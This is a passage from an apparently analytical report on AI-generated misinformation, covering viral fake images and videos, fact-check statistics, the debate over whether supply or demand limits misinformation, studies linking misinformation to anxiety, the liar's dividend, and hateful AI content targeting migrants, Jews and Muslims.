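To compare how much attention each category gets, Chrysidis and colleagues added up the reposts, likes and replies for every post. They called a post viral if its total was in the top 1% for that month among misleading images or misleading videos. They then calculated what they call the virality share:

virality share = (category's proportion of viral posts) ÷ (category's proportion of all posts)

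A value of 1 means the category is as common among viral posts as overall. AI-generated images averaged 1.56. Since AI-generated images made up 16.3% of the misleading images, this suggests they made up about 25% of the viral ones (1.56 × 16.3%). The same calculation for video gives 16% (1.25 × 12.8%).

The estimate of a quarter is rough because it multiplies an average of monthly ratios (1.56) by a share for the whole period (16.3%). The same calculation for all three categories of image gives an impossible total of 104%. The top 1% is also only about 20 image posts a month, roughly five of them AI-made, so a couple of popular fakes can noticeably change a month's result. Still, AI was over-represented in most months, and Drolsbach and colleagues also found an advantage for AI using a different method.

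Both studies also find that AI posts do particularly well on likes. Miscaptioned posts get relatively more reposts and replies, which Chrysidis and colleagues interpret as a sign of discussion or controversy. For someone trying to start a rumour about a hostel, an argument among local residents may be more useful than many likes from people abroad.

### What European fact-checkers find

Professional fact-checkers report similar proportions. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network, surveys its fact-checking organisations every month and publishes the results. EDMO (2025) reported a record AI share of 12% for October 2025. The share exceeded 12% in both November (EDMO, 2025) and December (EDMO, *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise*, 2026).

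| Month | Fact-checking articles | Articles on AI content | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
| November 2025 | 1,486 | 205 | 14% |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| July 2026 | 1,397 | 253 | 18% |
| September 2026 | 1,525 | 235 | 15% |

The share rose after December and peaked at 20% in January and March 2026, according to Jornal Económico's *Notícias falsas criadas ou manipuladas com IA continuam a aumentar* (2026). It fell in April and May and recovered in June and July, according to *IA volta a ser muito utilizada para desinformar* (2026), a report by the Portuguese broadcaster RTP. The July numbers in the table come from Jornal Económico's *Desinformação criada com recurso à IA volta a aumentar* (2026). The share fell again in August, then returned to its June level of 15% in September.

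Small changes in this series mean little. In November the share reached a record even though fact-checkers wrote five fewer articles about AI than in October, because they wrote fewer articles overall. July had 253 AI cases and December had 252, yet July's share was two points higher. The set of organisations that answer the questionnaire also changes, with 38 responding in December, 30 in July and 35 in September. A fake that several of them debunk is counted several times.

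In August, a migration crisis in Ceuta, a Spanish city on the coast of North Africa, set off a wave of false stories about migrants. The figures in EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) imply that immigration was the subject of about 22% of all fact-checks that month, yet AI's share fell. One month is weak evidence, but people who want to mislead others may have less use for AI when a crisis produces plenty of real footage.

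In September people shared fake AI videos of floods in Nepal and Tibet and of an eruption of Indonesia's Anak Krakatau volcano, probably to make money, according to EDMO. The flood videos were one of the five false stories that circulated most widely in Europe that month. Another, about Ukrainians being forced to the front, combined AI with other misleading material. EDMO describes the remaining three simply as misleading.

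### What the counts leave out

All of these figures are based on items that somebody noticed and chose to correct. They could overstate AI's share, since fact-checkers have limited time and a synthetic picture may be easier to debunk than a vague rumour. They could also understate it, because a convincing fake that nobody recognises is never counted. Nobody knows which error is bigger, and software can't resolve this because the automatic detectors that Chrysidis and colleagues tested missed more AI images as generators improved.

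AI-written text is the largest gap in these counts. A fake photograph may contain a hand with six fingers, but a false sentence usually contains nothing to show that a chatbot wrote it, and participants in Spitale and colleagues' experiment could only guess whether a text was AI-written. People who write corrections also have little reason to ask. If someone posts that the reservoir in Eastbrook is poisoned, the useful reply is that the water company has found silt, whether a person or an AI wrote the post. In Drolsbach and colleagues' study, Gemma would be given a note that doesn't mention AI, and the post would be counted among the other 93%, as would most of the posts that repeated DC Weekly's invented story about yachts.

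Small numbers for AI text are hard to interpret because they reflect how rarely people recognise it at least as much as how rarely others use it. Only two of the 112 cases in Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* featured text from a chatbot, and fewer than 1% of the posts in Drolsbach and colleagues' sample were AI posts without media.

Private messages are also missing, because fact-checkers can't see what people send each other on WhatsApp unless someone passes it on. For *How prevalent is AI misinformation?*, Garimella and Chauchard (2024) collected messages that WhatsApp users in India agreed to donate. AI content made up about 1% of nearly 2,000 messages that had been forwarded many times. The figure is probably higher now, because the messages date from 2023, before today's video generators.

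The counts also omit content that makes no checkable claim, such as the video of the crying pensioner, even if it affects how viewers feel about immigration.

### Is supply or demand the limit?

Even with a perfect count of AI-made falsehoods, researchers would not know whether AI had increased the amount of misinformation that people see. If AI makes 15% of it, those fakes may have added to the total, or they may have replaced old photographs that people would otherwise have shared, leaving the total unchanged.

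*Misinformation Reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown, mainly because demand, rather than supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. The internet already contains far more of it than anyone could read, yet most people see little because they get their news from mainstream sources. Those who consume a lot tend to have strong partisan views or to distrust institutions, and they have no trouble finding more. Making misinformation cheaper to produce therefore does not increase the number of people who want it.

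Simon, Altay and Mercier also doubted that better quality would matter much. People could make convincing fakes before generative AI, but often didn't bother, since a crude fake is good enough for an audience that wants to believe it. A case from the summer of 2026, described by RTP, fits this argument. A doctored photograph appeared to show the town hall of Odemira in Portugal flying the flags of Bangladesh, India and Nepal, and it fed claims about the number of immigrants there. Anyone with ordinary editing software could have made it twenty years ago. They also pointed out that a text generator doesn't supply the personal data needed to tailor a message, or a way to get it to the right person.

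*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on what people see online and found that average exposure to false and inflammatory content is low, and that most of it is concentrated in a small group who are strongly motivated to look for such content. For example, in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg and colleagues, 2019), 1% of the users studied accounted for 80% of the exposure to fake news sites.

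Budak and colleagues want to hold platforms accountable for what the heaviest consumers of misinformation see, because the risk of real-world harm is greatest there. They also warn that there is little research on countries outside the United States and Western Europe, and that the harm may be worse in those countries. Their distinction between average and heavy consumers matters a great deal for public disorder, because a few people can be enough to cause it, as in Eastbrook.

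### Objections to the demand argument

Other researchers think this view understates the danger. In *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*, Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2024) point to false beliefs that had serious consequences, such as the belief that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election. Such cases show that misinformation can matter, but they are weaker evidence about AI, because prominent politicians spread the election claim and it would have reached a huge audience without AI.

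A more technical objection is that studies of exposure often look only at websites known for fake news or at claims that fact-checkers have rated false. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) estimated how posts affected Americans' willingness to be vaccinated. It found that posts that raised doubts about vaccines but that fact-checkers had not flagged reduced willingness 46 times as much as flagged posts did. Many of the unflagged posts were accurate reports with a misleading emphasis, and far more people saw them. If the estimate is right, low exposure to outright falsehoods is less reassuring than it seems, and a count of AI fakes covers only a small part of the problem.

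Some demand for false content may also have gone unmet before AI. DC Weekly's operators, for instance, were short of suitably slanted articles until they used a text generator. The same could be true for small languages and small towns. Someone looking for false articles may find hundreds in English about vaccines but none about the water in Eastbrook.

The argument that demand limits the spread of misinformation is weakest in crises. Simon, Altay and Mercier describe people who are content with mainstream news, which is true of most people on most days. But when reliable information is scarce in a crisis, demand extends well beyond the usual fringe, and supply may be the limit. Rumours and old footage can also meet that demand, though, so AI doesn't necessarily make the problem much worse.

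### How the newer counts bear on the dispute

The best support for Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument is the dominance of miscaptioned media. Image generators had been widely available for more than two years by the end of the period covered by the CONVEX data, yet most people who wanted to mislead others with a picture still used a real one. We would expect this if the quality of fakes were seldom the obstacle to misleading people.

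The European figures offer weaker support. AI's share of fact-checks rose quickly in late 2025 but then moved between about 15% and 20% in the months of 2026 with available figures, even though generators kept getting better and cheaper. If supply alone determined how much AI misinformation circulated, the share would probably have kept rising. But the number of fact-checks depends mainly on the number of fact-checkers, so the amount of false content in Europe, AI-made and otherwise, could double without much effect on the figures.

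Measuring what people come across on a platform would be a better test. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, leads a project that has done this twice on six large platforms in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia, most recently in October 2025. *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports that the results of the two rounds were consistent, and attributes this to lasting features of the platforms rather than short-term noise. That fits poorly with the idea of a sudden flood, although two rounds are too few to establish a trend. It also suggests that how platforms choose what to show matters, in addition to supply and demand.

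AI fakes go viral more often than other fakes, which counts against the stronger version of the demand argument. If they merely replaced older kinds of fake one for one, they should go viral about as often. Something about them, perhaps novelty or visual appeal, attracts attention. But that attention might otherwise have gone to other falsehoods, and much of it goes to entertainment, so this doesn't prove that people end up believing more false things.

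The newer counts can't confirm or refute Budak and colleagues on how concentrated the audience is, because they record how often people saw a post but not who saw it. There is slight evidence that AI misinformation is less concentrated at its source. In Drolsbach and colleagues' data, the accounts behind AI posts had 1.44 misleading posts each, compared with 2.43 for the others. They also had fewer followers, 596,000 on average against 882,000, yet X showed their posts more often. This may be because X's ranking system showed the posts to people who didn't follow the accounts and weren't looking for such content. If so, the audience for AI fakes may be wider than the fringe that seeks out fake news sites. Researchers would need records of what individual users saw to check this, and the platforms hold those records.

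## Does it make people anxious, or make them doubt true reports?

Fake pictures of disasters have made share prices dip for a few minutes and stopped trains for an hour and a half. It is much less clear whether AI-made falsehoods leave people anxious for weeks. The pandemic studies that link misinformation to anxiety came before ChatGPT, and they can't establish that one caused the other. People can doubt true reports without being afraid, so the Eastbrook residents who mistake the water company's real message for a fake may be calm.

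Anxiety and distrust of true reports need different measurements. Fear may last only until someone has phoned a neighbour, so researchers have to measure it immediately, whereas common anxiety questionnaires ask about the last two weeks. Distrust may not show until someone fails to act on a true report.

### What the pandemic studies found

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Associations Between COVID-19 Misinformation Exposure and Belief With COVID-19 Knowledge*, surveyed 1,049 adults in and around Seoul on 23 April 2020. They asked people which of 12 false claims identified by WHO they had come across in the previous three months. About 68% had come across at least one. Two other questions measured anxiety on a scale from 0 to 6, where 3 or more indicates a high risk. Of the people who had come across misinformation, 20.8% scored 3 or more, compared with 14.1% of the others.

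The researchers express this difference as an odds ratio. The odds of high anxiety are the share of people who have it divided by the share who don't, which gives 0.263 for the exposed group (20.8 ÷ 79.2) and 0.164 for the rest (14.1 ÷ 85.9). Dividing the first by the second gives an unadjusted odds ratio of 1.6. After adjusting for sex, age, education, income and whether people lived alone, Lee and colleagues got 1.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.24 to 2.61. The ratios for symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress were 1.47 and 1.97. An odds ratio of 1.80 can sound larger than it is, since the unadjusted gap is about seven more anxious people in every hundred.

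The content of the claims makes it doubtful that misinformation caused the anxiety. The two most common were that people could reuse a mask after steaming it and that they could reuse one after spraying it with alcohol. About half of the exposed group had come across each. Almost a third had heard that drinking tea prevents infection, and only 22% had heard that the virus was man-made. Advice about steaming a mask is unlikely to frighten anyone, but people who are already frightened may well look for ways to make a mask last longer.

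The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it measured exposure and anxiety on the same day. People who were already anxious may have read more about the virus and so seen more false claims, or they may have remembered false claims better. *Trust in information sources as a moderator* treats anxiety as a possible cause of false beliefs, and notes that distressed people looked for more information, hoping it would comfort them. Another factor could also raise both exposure and anxiety. *COVID-19 misinformation*, a survey of 3,150 people in Jordan in the same month, found more anxiety among people on lower incomes, and in Seoul people on lower incomes had also come across more misinformation. Lee and colleagues adjusted for income, but not for how many hours people spent reading about the virus or whether they had been anxious before the pandemic.

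One way to get further is to follow the same people over time. Verma, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2022), in *Examining the impact of sharing COVID-19 misinformation online on mental health*, did this with Twitter posts from January 2019 to July 2020. They compared 1,288 users who had shared at least five false posts about COVID-19 with 31,002 who had shared none. One program identified the false posts and another scored the anxiety in each user's language. The researchers then grouped users who had been similar beforehand, including in how anxious their posts were, and compared how much their scores rose:

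additional increase = (rise among sharers − rise among non-sharers) ÷ rise among non-sharers

The result was about 2, meaning that if a typical non-sharer's score rose by one point, a similar sharer's rose by three. Afterwards, sharers scored 0.59 standard deviations higher on average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average sharer would score higher than about 72% of non-sharers.

That is a large difference, and Verma and colleagues describe it as causal, but there is a problem with the timing. They measured each sharer's anxiety before and after the first false post, but a user needed five such posts to count as a sharer. Suppose two people each share one false post in March. One of them then loses a job, becomes anxious and shares four more. Only that person counts as a sharer, so the anxiety from the job loss looks like an effect of misinformation. The additional increase was about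 1.1 when the researchers required three false posts and 4.6 when they required seven. This could mean that more misinformation does more harm, but selecting users this way would produce the same pattern.

The study also measured sharing, which is much less common than reading, and it inferred anxiety from the words in people's posts. Someone who keeps posting that the virus is a biological weapon will probably sound alarmed even if they aren't anxious. The study gives a better reason than the Seoul survey to suspect that misinformation increases anxiety, but it provides little evidence about people who see misinformation without sharing it.

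### What an experiment on AI content would need

None of these studies involved AI-made content. Zhou and colleagues did find more words expressing anxiety in GPT-3's rewrites of COVID-19 misinformation, but a word count doesn't measure how readers feel, and some readers may find an overwrought post less convincing.

A randomised experiment would settle which came first, because chance would decide who saw the false content. Verma and colleagues thought such a trial could be unethical during the pandemic, since it would expose people to claims that might make them anxious. Researchers could reduce the risk by inventing an emergency in a fictional town and telling participants the truth straight afterwards. They would need to compare an AI-written rumour with a human-written rumour and with an accurate report of the same emergency, because otherwise they might only measure how people react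 to the emergency itself.

Even a well-designed experiment of this kind would mostly measure brief fear. Researchers would tell participants the truth after ten minutes to end their fear, so the experiment couldn't show what happens to someone who sees a new fake every day for a month. To study that, researchers would have to record what people see in ordinary life and question them repeatedly, starting before a crisis.

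### The Pentagon picture

False alarms are another source of evidence, because institutions sometimes record what they did and when. A picture of black smoke beside a large building spread on social media on the morning of 22 May 2023, with the claim that there had been an explosion near the Pentagon. It first appeared on a Facebook account that also posted about the QAnon conspiracy theory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). The Russian state broadcaster RT and the financial site ZeroHedge then shared it on Twitter, as did Bloomberg Feed, an account that had paid for a blue verification mark but had no connection to Bloomberg News.

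Just after 10 a.m. the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 0.3%. Jamaica Observer's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market* reports that gold and US government bonds briefly rose, as they often do when investors are afraid. Fox Business' *Fake Pentagon explosion image goes viral on Twitter, sparking further AI concerns* reports that the Dow Jones index fell 80 points between 10:06 and 10:10 and recovered at around 10:13, when news of the hoax came out. According to The Star's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* (2023), the whole dip lasted ten minutes.

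The local fire department posted its denial just before 10:30, according to the PolitiFact fact-checker Tom Kertscher. On these timings, prices had recovered about 15 minutes earlier. Other people had already begun to question the picture. Nick Waters of Bellingcat, a group that investigates events using public material, pointed out that the fence merged into the crowd barriers and that nobody else had posted a picture or claimed to have seen the explosion. The lack of other witnesses is a useful clue however good the fake is, but it's much less useful for an event in a remote place, where there might be only one witness anyway.

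An older hoax did more damage without AI. In April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) and posted that an explosion at the White House had injured President Obama. *FaNDS* (2020) puts the fall in the S&P 500 at 0.9%, three times the fall after the fake Pentagon picture in 2023. *Manipulation and abuse on social media* (2015) reports that the market lost $136 billion in value in three minutes. A short text from a trusted news agency's account moved prices more than a picture from dubious accounts, although an injured president would also be bigger news than smoke near the Pentagon. Both falls are rough measures of fear, because computer programs do much of the trading and share prices don't show how many ordinary people the picture frightened.

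### The bridge at Lancaster

In early December 2025 a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire in northwest England, causing no reported damage. But a picture on social media appeared to show severe damage to the Carlisle Bridge, which carries the railway through Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) reports that 32 passenger and freight services were delayed. Network Rail complained of unnecessary delays, a cost to the taxpayer and extra work for its frontline teams.

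This was a sensible response to uncertainty and needn't have involved any fear. The minister Lord Hendy told Parliament that Network Rail had treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report, such as a call from a member of the public (Parallel Parliament, *Railways*, 2025). He said its teams warn or stop trains and send staff to look, while checking drivers' reports, security cameras and sensors on the structure. Even if the controllers had thought the picture was almost certainly fake, a short delay would have been better than the risk of sending a train onto a broken bridge.

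So a hoaxer might have stopped the trains with a phone call. AI's role is also uncertain. Lord Hendy called the picture AI-generated, but the law firm CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) noted that its exact origin was unverified and that nobody had opened a formal investigation. An image generator would, however, let one person produce many more plausible reports. After a stronger earthquake, someone could post fake pictures of forty damaged bridges in an evening, and there might not be enough inspectors to visit them all quickly, which could delay the inspection of real damage.

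### Disaster rumours in China

China's police publish many cases of AI-made disaster rumours. In July 2026 the Ministry of Public Security released a batch of 20, which the news site Hangzhou Net (杭州网) republished as *净网：网警发20起涉汛涉灾谣言案例* (2026). The first five are AI videos, including one of a flood sweeping away a railway bridge and one of an earthquake in Chongqing. The ministry used the same sentence for all five, saying the video had misled many users, caused panic among some local users and disrupted flood relief. It gave no figures for emergency calls, evacuations or diverted rescue teams for any of the five. The repeated wording probably reflects what the police need to establish for a penalty more than what they observed.

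In Pengshan, a district in Sichuan province, a local man photographed a riverside park, used an AI program to make it look flooded, and posted the result with a local location tag. When people asked where it was, he confirmed that it was the park, and local users quickly began to share the post. Police noticed it on 23 July during a routine check of social media and went to the park, where the water was at its normal level and the paths and roads were intact. They traced the man and made him delete the post. In 千龙网's *视频丨AI生成视频拼接虚假场景 这些涉台风信息都是谣言！* (2026), an officer says that a fake like this could very easily cause panic. The officer is describing a risk, and the report describes only the police response in any detail.

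Text can start such a rumour too. One user asked an AI tool for a 700-character article about a sudden magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Tianjin, then added earthquake photographs from the web. According to *AI造谣正在“以假乱真”，这些典型谣言，每个人都可能中招* (2026), from the rumour-debunking service 全国网络辟谣, the result was enough to cause panic. But people in Tianjin could not have believed it for long, because they would have felt an earthquake of that size. The people most likely to be frightened were those who had parents or children in Tianjin but lived too far away to know whether it had happened, and their fear would normally end once they reached their relatives by phone.

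In another case, a fake video showed the glass bridge at Zhangjiajie, a tourist attraction in Hunan province, collapsing as people fled. The caption advised viewers to stay at home, where it was safer. The police account in 凤凰网's *2026年度使用AI工具编造传播网络谣言10起典型案例公布* (2026) again mentions public panic. Comparing ticket sales in the days before and after the video would be an easy way to measure whether people stayed away.

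The wildfire service in British Columbia, Canada, warned residents in 2025 about viral AI pictures of fires. *AI-generated misinformation can create confusion and hinder responses during emergencies*, an article by two York University researchers, argues that such pictures can spread panic and delay evacuations, but its only direct evidence is comments from some people who thought the pictures were real. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, a review of incidents with synthetic images. They point out that case reports don't measure how much such images change audiences' behavior.

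In a private case in October 2025, a woman in Anhui province sent her husband, who was out at dinner, an AI picture of a homeless man entering their home. He believed it and called the police, who rushed to the house (Zhu, 2025, *AI 'Homeless Man' Prank in China Triggers Police Response*). Nobody else had vouched for the picture, but it showed his own home and came from his wife. A stranger's picture of a flooded street has neither advantage, though adding a familiar landmark, as the man in Pengshan did, can make the place recognizable.

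### When real evidence looks fake

The false alarms above ended quickly once someone had checked, but each one may also make people doubt the next report. Network Rail still has to take that report seriously because it is responsible for the bridge. But a resident who has fallen for two fake flood reports may stay at home when a third one is real.

People can also exploit this doubt. The liar's dividend is the advantage someone gains when the existence of convincing fakes lets them dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Popular AI (2026), in *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, traces the term to a 2019 article by the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron. Suppose a neighbour films the ten men breaking the hostel's windows in Eastbrook, and one of them says the video is AI-generated. He doesn't have to make a fake or prove anything, but the neighbour now has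 to defend the video before anyone discusses what it shows.

Remarks by President Emmanuel Macron of France show how a similar doubt can arise without a lie. On 21 October 2026, four days after protests over living costs had turned into riots, he told reporters in Qatar that people had seen "AI-generated images depicting scenes that never actually happened in France". He also said that foreign leaders, including Donald Trump, had exploited the unrest, and that it was completely false that hordes of migrants and Islamists had invaded the country. The AP report *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (ABC News, 2026) notes that Macron didn't specify which images he meant or how he knew they were false.

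Macron was right that fakes existed. Journalists had found some, and they had also documented real fires, looting and attacks on police vehicles. This isn't a clear case of the liar's dividend, because he didn't deny the riots and there is no sign that he had a genuine video in mind. But someone who had watched a real video of the looting couldn't tell whether he meant that one. People who trust Macron could dismiss any unwelcome clip as fake, and people who distrust him could take his remark as an attempt to hide what had happened. He could have avoided much of this by naming two or three fakes and saying how his staff had identified them.

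Experiments suggest that politicians can gain support by calling true reports fake, at least when the reports are written. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians, and some then read a statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. The statement raised support for the politician among people who had read about the scandal, but made little difference among those who had seen a video of it. The false denials also did not reduce general trust in the media, which counts against the idea that every such claim makes people more cynical.

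These results are only partly reassuring for a crisis. The denials worked against text reports, and much of the important information in the first hours is text, such as an evacuation order or a message about the water supply. The experiments also took place before Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, when most people had good reason to think that a realistic video was real, so video may offer less protection now. However, a politician's supporters often want to believe a denial, while most people in the path of a flood want accurate information about it.

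In an earlier experiment, reported in *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed a synthetic video of Barack Obama to 2,005 people in Britain. More of them were unsure about it than believed it, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. The researchers could control who saw which version of the video but not who became unsure, so the link with trust is weaker evidence than the rest. Less trust in social media may also be reasonable, but it becomes a problem if people extend it to the fire service's account because it is on the same website.

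### The cost of warnings

Officials and journalists often warn people about fakes, and these warnings can have effects of their own. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch tested this with Americans in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (2024). They found that alarming messages about disinformation made participants see it as a greater threat, lowered their satisfaction with democracy, and increased their support for strict limits on online speech. That support could matter in an emergency, when governments can bring in such limits by decree, as some did early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

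Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured political attitudes, so their experiment doesn't establish that warnings make people reject a true report. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to showing this. The researchers ran experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, who saw fact-checks, tips on spotting misinformation or news coverage of the problem. All three reduced belief in false statements, but also in true ones.

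Whether that is a good trade depends partly on how much of what people see is false. Suppose a resident reads 100 posts about a flood, 90 of them true, and believes 80% of the true posts and 40% of the false ones. A general warning about AI fakes lowers these rates to 70% and 20%. The resident now believes two fewer false posts (two instead of four) but nine fewer true ones (63 instead of 72). If half the posts were false, the same warning would lead the resident to believe ten fewer false posts and only five fewer true ones.

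These numbers are invented, and a simple count wrongly treats all beliefs as equally important. Disbelieving a real order to leave a valley may get someone killed, which is far worse than missing a walk because of a false report that a park is under water. Budak and colleagues found that most people normally see little false content, so the first calculation is the better guide to an ordinary week. In the first hours after a disaster, the share of falsehoods may be much higher, but true warnings are also most valuable then. A water company that has to mention the fakes would therefore do well to include something residents can check in the same message, such as the cause of the brown water, the test results and a number to call.

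## Does it increase hostility towards particular groups?

A fake picture contributed to antisemitic abuse of a man who had survived the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach, and AI-made posts mocking Muslims and migrants have had millions of views. It is much less clear whether such content makes people more hostile. The best causal evidence comes from Germany and Russia, where economists found that social media can increase hate crime, but their studies cover a period before generative AI was widely used.

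### Invented crimes, caricatures and songs

Some of this content shows members of a group doing something they never did. In August 2026 several Facebook accounts shared AI-generated clips of police arresting a woman in a niqab in a supermarket. Full Fact's *Videos of woman in niqab telling police ‘you can’t arrest me’* (2026) identified the clips as fake. An image from February 2025 appeared to show a "migrant mob" with axes in a Birmingham hospital. No such incident took place, but Elon Musk shared the image and it had more than 1.7 million views, according to *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026). Another picture showed police officers kneeling before a group of Muslims, with the caption "Only traitors bow to Invaders".

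A hospital can deny a false report that it was attacked, but caricature is harder to correct because it makes no claim about a particular event. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) found a video, with nearly 4 million views, in which a white man shouts through a megaphone at South Asian people approaching the shore in a small boat that they can come in only if they promise to wear deodorant. Other videos depict the future, so nobody can check them. The far-right activist Tommy Robinson reposted one called "London in 2050", which gained over half a million views on X, according to TRT World.

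Political parties use the same material. EDMO's *How the European far right is using AI-generated content to engage voters* describes a video that the French politician Éric Zemmour posted in 2024, in which AI images showed "mass immigration" and unsafe streets as consequences of Emmanuel Macron's presidency. ISD's *The use of generative AI by the German Far Right* (2025) found that the party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) was central to the trend in Germany and that far-right AI content did especially well on TikTok.

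Music can also spread stereotypes. "Verknallt in einen Talahon", a song with an AI-generated tune and voice, entered the German singles chart in August 2024. "Talahon" is slang for a certain kind of young man from an immigrant family, and critics called the song racist. Its maker said he wrote the lyrics himself and meant them as satire, so the stereotype was not AI-generated.

### Crowds that never gathered

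Videos of fabricated protests show thousands of people who seem to agree with one another, and they need not mention a minority. In September 2026 Euronews reported on a wave of TikTok videos of protests that never happened, supposedly filmed in Germany, France, Italy, Ireland, Portugal and Britain over the previous four months. Some had more than 300,000 views, according to *KI-Videos auf TikTok* (Wannenmacher, 2026), an account of the findings for the Austrian fact-checking site Mimikama.

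The videos typically show a reporter in front of a huge crowd with flags, holding a microphone with a real broadcaster's logo. People are angry about "the state of the country", but nobody explains what they want. Captions add slogans and the names of parties, and at the end viewers are asked to comment, for instance by naming the city they are watching from. One Portuguese video used the logo of the public broadcaster RTP, which told Euronews that the woman shown as its reporter didn't work there. The same video shows a building where the river Tagus should be, a mistake only someone who knows Lisbon would spot.

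Several of the German videos contained text supporting the AfD, and some commenters called on such parties to intervene, for example on migration. Euronews' *Wave of AI videos showing far-right protests in Europe spreads online* (2026) found no evidence that a party was behind the videos. It quotes experts who think the aim is to "amplify societal polarisation", but this is a guess because nobody has identified the makers.

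British examples are similar. Full Fact's *AI-generated video of Manchester protest shared on social media* (2026) describes a clip captioned "Do you stand with this massive crowd?". Full Fact's *AI-generated protest video shared thousands of times online* (2026) describes a video from November in which a man claims that the mainstream media refuses to show the march. His claim gives viewers a reason why no newspaper has reported it. Real anti-immigration protests had taken place in Gosport, on England's south coast, but a video of a crowd there chanting "Deport" was fake. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) notes that the video's own caption said so. A viewer who saw the caption could still have taken the video for a reconstruction of something that happened. Wannenmacher makes the same point about TikTok's AI labels.

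The largest count of fabricated protest videos is in *TikTok is financing polarization in Europe and elsewhere* (2026), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es. It tracked 550 TikTok accounts that had posted over 5,800 of these videos about 18 countries, with more than 89 million views in total. The average was about 15,000 views per video, so the European videos with 300,000 were unusually successful. The protests also supported different causes. Maldita.es' *TikTok polarization industry* (2026) mentions fake crowds in Iran and Venezuela and others supporting Palestine. Many of the accounts wanted followers and money, and crowds chanting about immigrants were one of several kinds of video they posted.

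Fake crowds could increase open hostility towards immigrants even if they persuade nobody that immigration is bad. People who already dislike immigrants may keep quiet because they think others would disapprove. *From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020) tested this in strongly Republican American states just before the 2016 election. The researchers offered to donate money to an anti-immigration organisation on participants' behalf. Participants were less willing to accept if they thought someone might learn of their choice, but this reluctance disappeared when the researchers first told them that Donald Trump was certain to win their state. The forecast seems to have changed what people thought they could do openly, without much changing their private views.

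A fake crowd might work in the same way, by making a view look more widely shared than it is. However, participants had good reason to believe a forecast about their own state, while a vague video of angry people in Manchester is weaker evidence of what a viewer's neighbours think.

### The Bondi Beach survivor

Two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach on 14 December 2025. A bullet grazed lawyer Arsen Ostrovsky's head, opening a wound down to the skull. He was preparing for surgery when he first saw AI-generated images portraying him as faking the wound, according to AAP's *Millimetres from death Bondi survivor fights AI lies*.

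The best-known image, which the Pravda network shared, shows a smiling man who looks like Ostrovsky sitting on the floor while a woman applies fake blood to his face. Full Fact's *Fake AI image of Bondi Beach victim having blood applied circulates online* reports that it had over 41,000 likes on X. Many captions called the attack a "false flag" (staged to blame an opponent) and Ostrovsky a "crisis actor" (someone paid to pretend to be injured). Someone altered another picture to remove his bandages.

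In June 2026 Ostrovsky told an Australian royal commission that he and his family had faced "a relentless tsunami of Jew hatred". Australian Jewish News' *Bondi survivor targeted* reports that much of the abuse drew on the fake images, including claims that the blood was ketchup and that he worked for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. The Royal Commission's exhibits include a file of antisemitic messages he received after the attack. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues also found threats against him among the responses to the image.

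This is better evidence of harm than a large number of views, because there is a known victim and many of the messages repeat the claim in the fakes. It is still hard to say how much AI added. Conspiracy theorists spent years harassing parents of children murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School in the United States in 2012, calling them crisis actors, without the help of image generators. After the Bondi attack, conspiracy theorists had AI-generated fakes that looked like proof before the victim had left hospital.

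The people who sent the messages may have hated Jews long before they saw the picture, but that would not have made the messages less harmful to Ostrovsky. A fake can do real damage by directing existing hatred at one person, even if it doesn't make more people hate Jews.

### A count from India

The most detailed count of AI-made hate content concerns Muslims in India. *AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2025) examined 297 public accounts on X, Facebook and Instagram that posted in Hindi or English and had a consistent record of hateful posts, many followers and high engagement. It found 1,326 posts from May 2023 to May 2025 that used AI visuals and contained explicit hatred of Muslims. Researchers checked each post by hand.

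The researchers sorted most of the posts into four themes. Some posts sexualised Muslim women. Others dehumanised Muslims, for instance by drawing them as snakes in skullcaps. A third group promoted conspiracy theories such as "Rail Jihad", the claim that Muslims are sabotaging India's trains. A fourth group made violence against Muslims look attractive or funny, sometimes in the gentle style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Hindu nationalist news outlets helped produce and spread the images.

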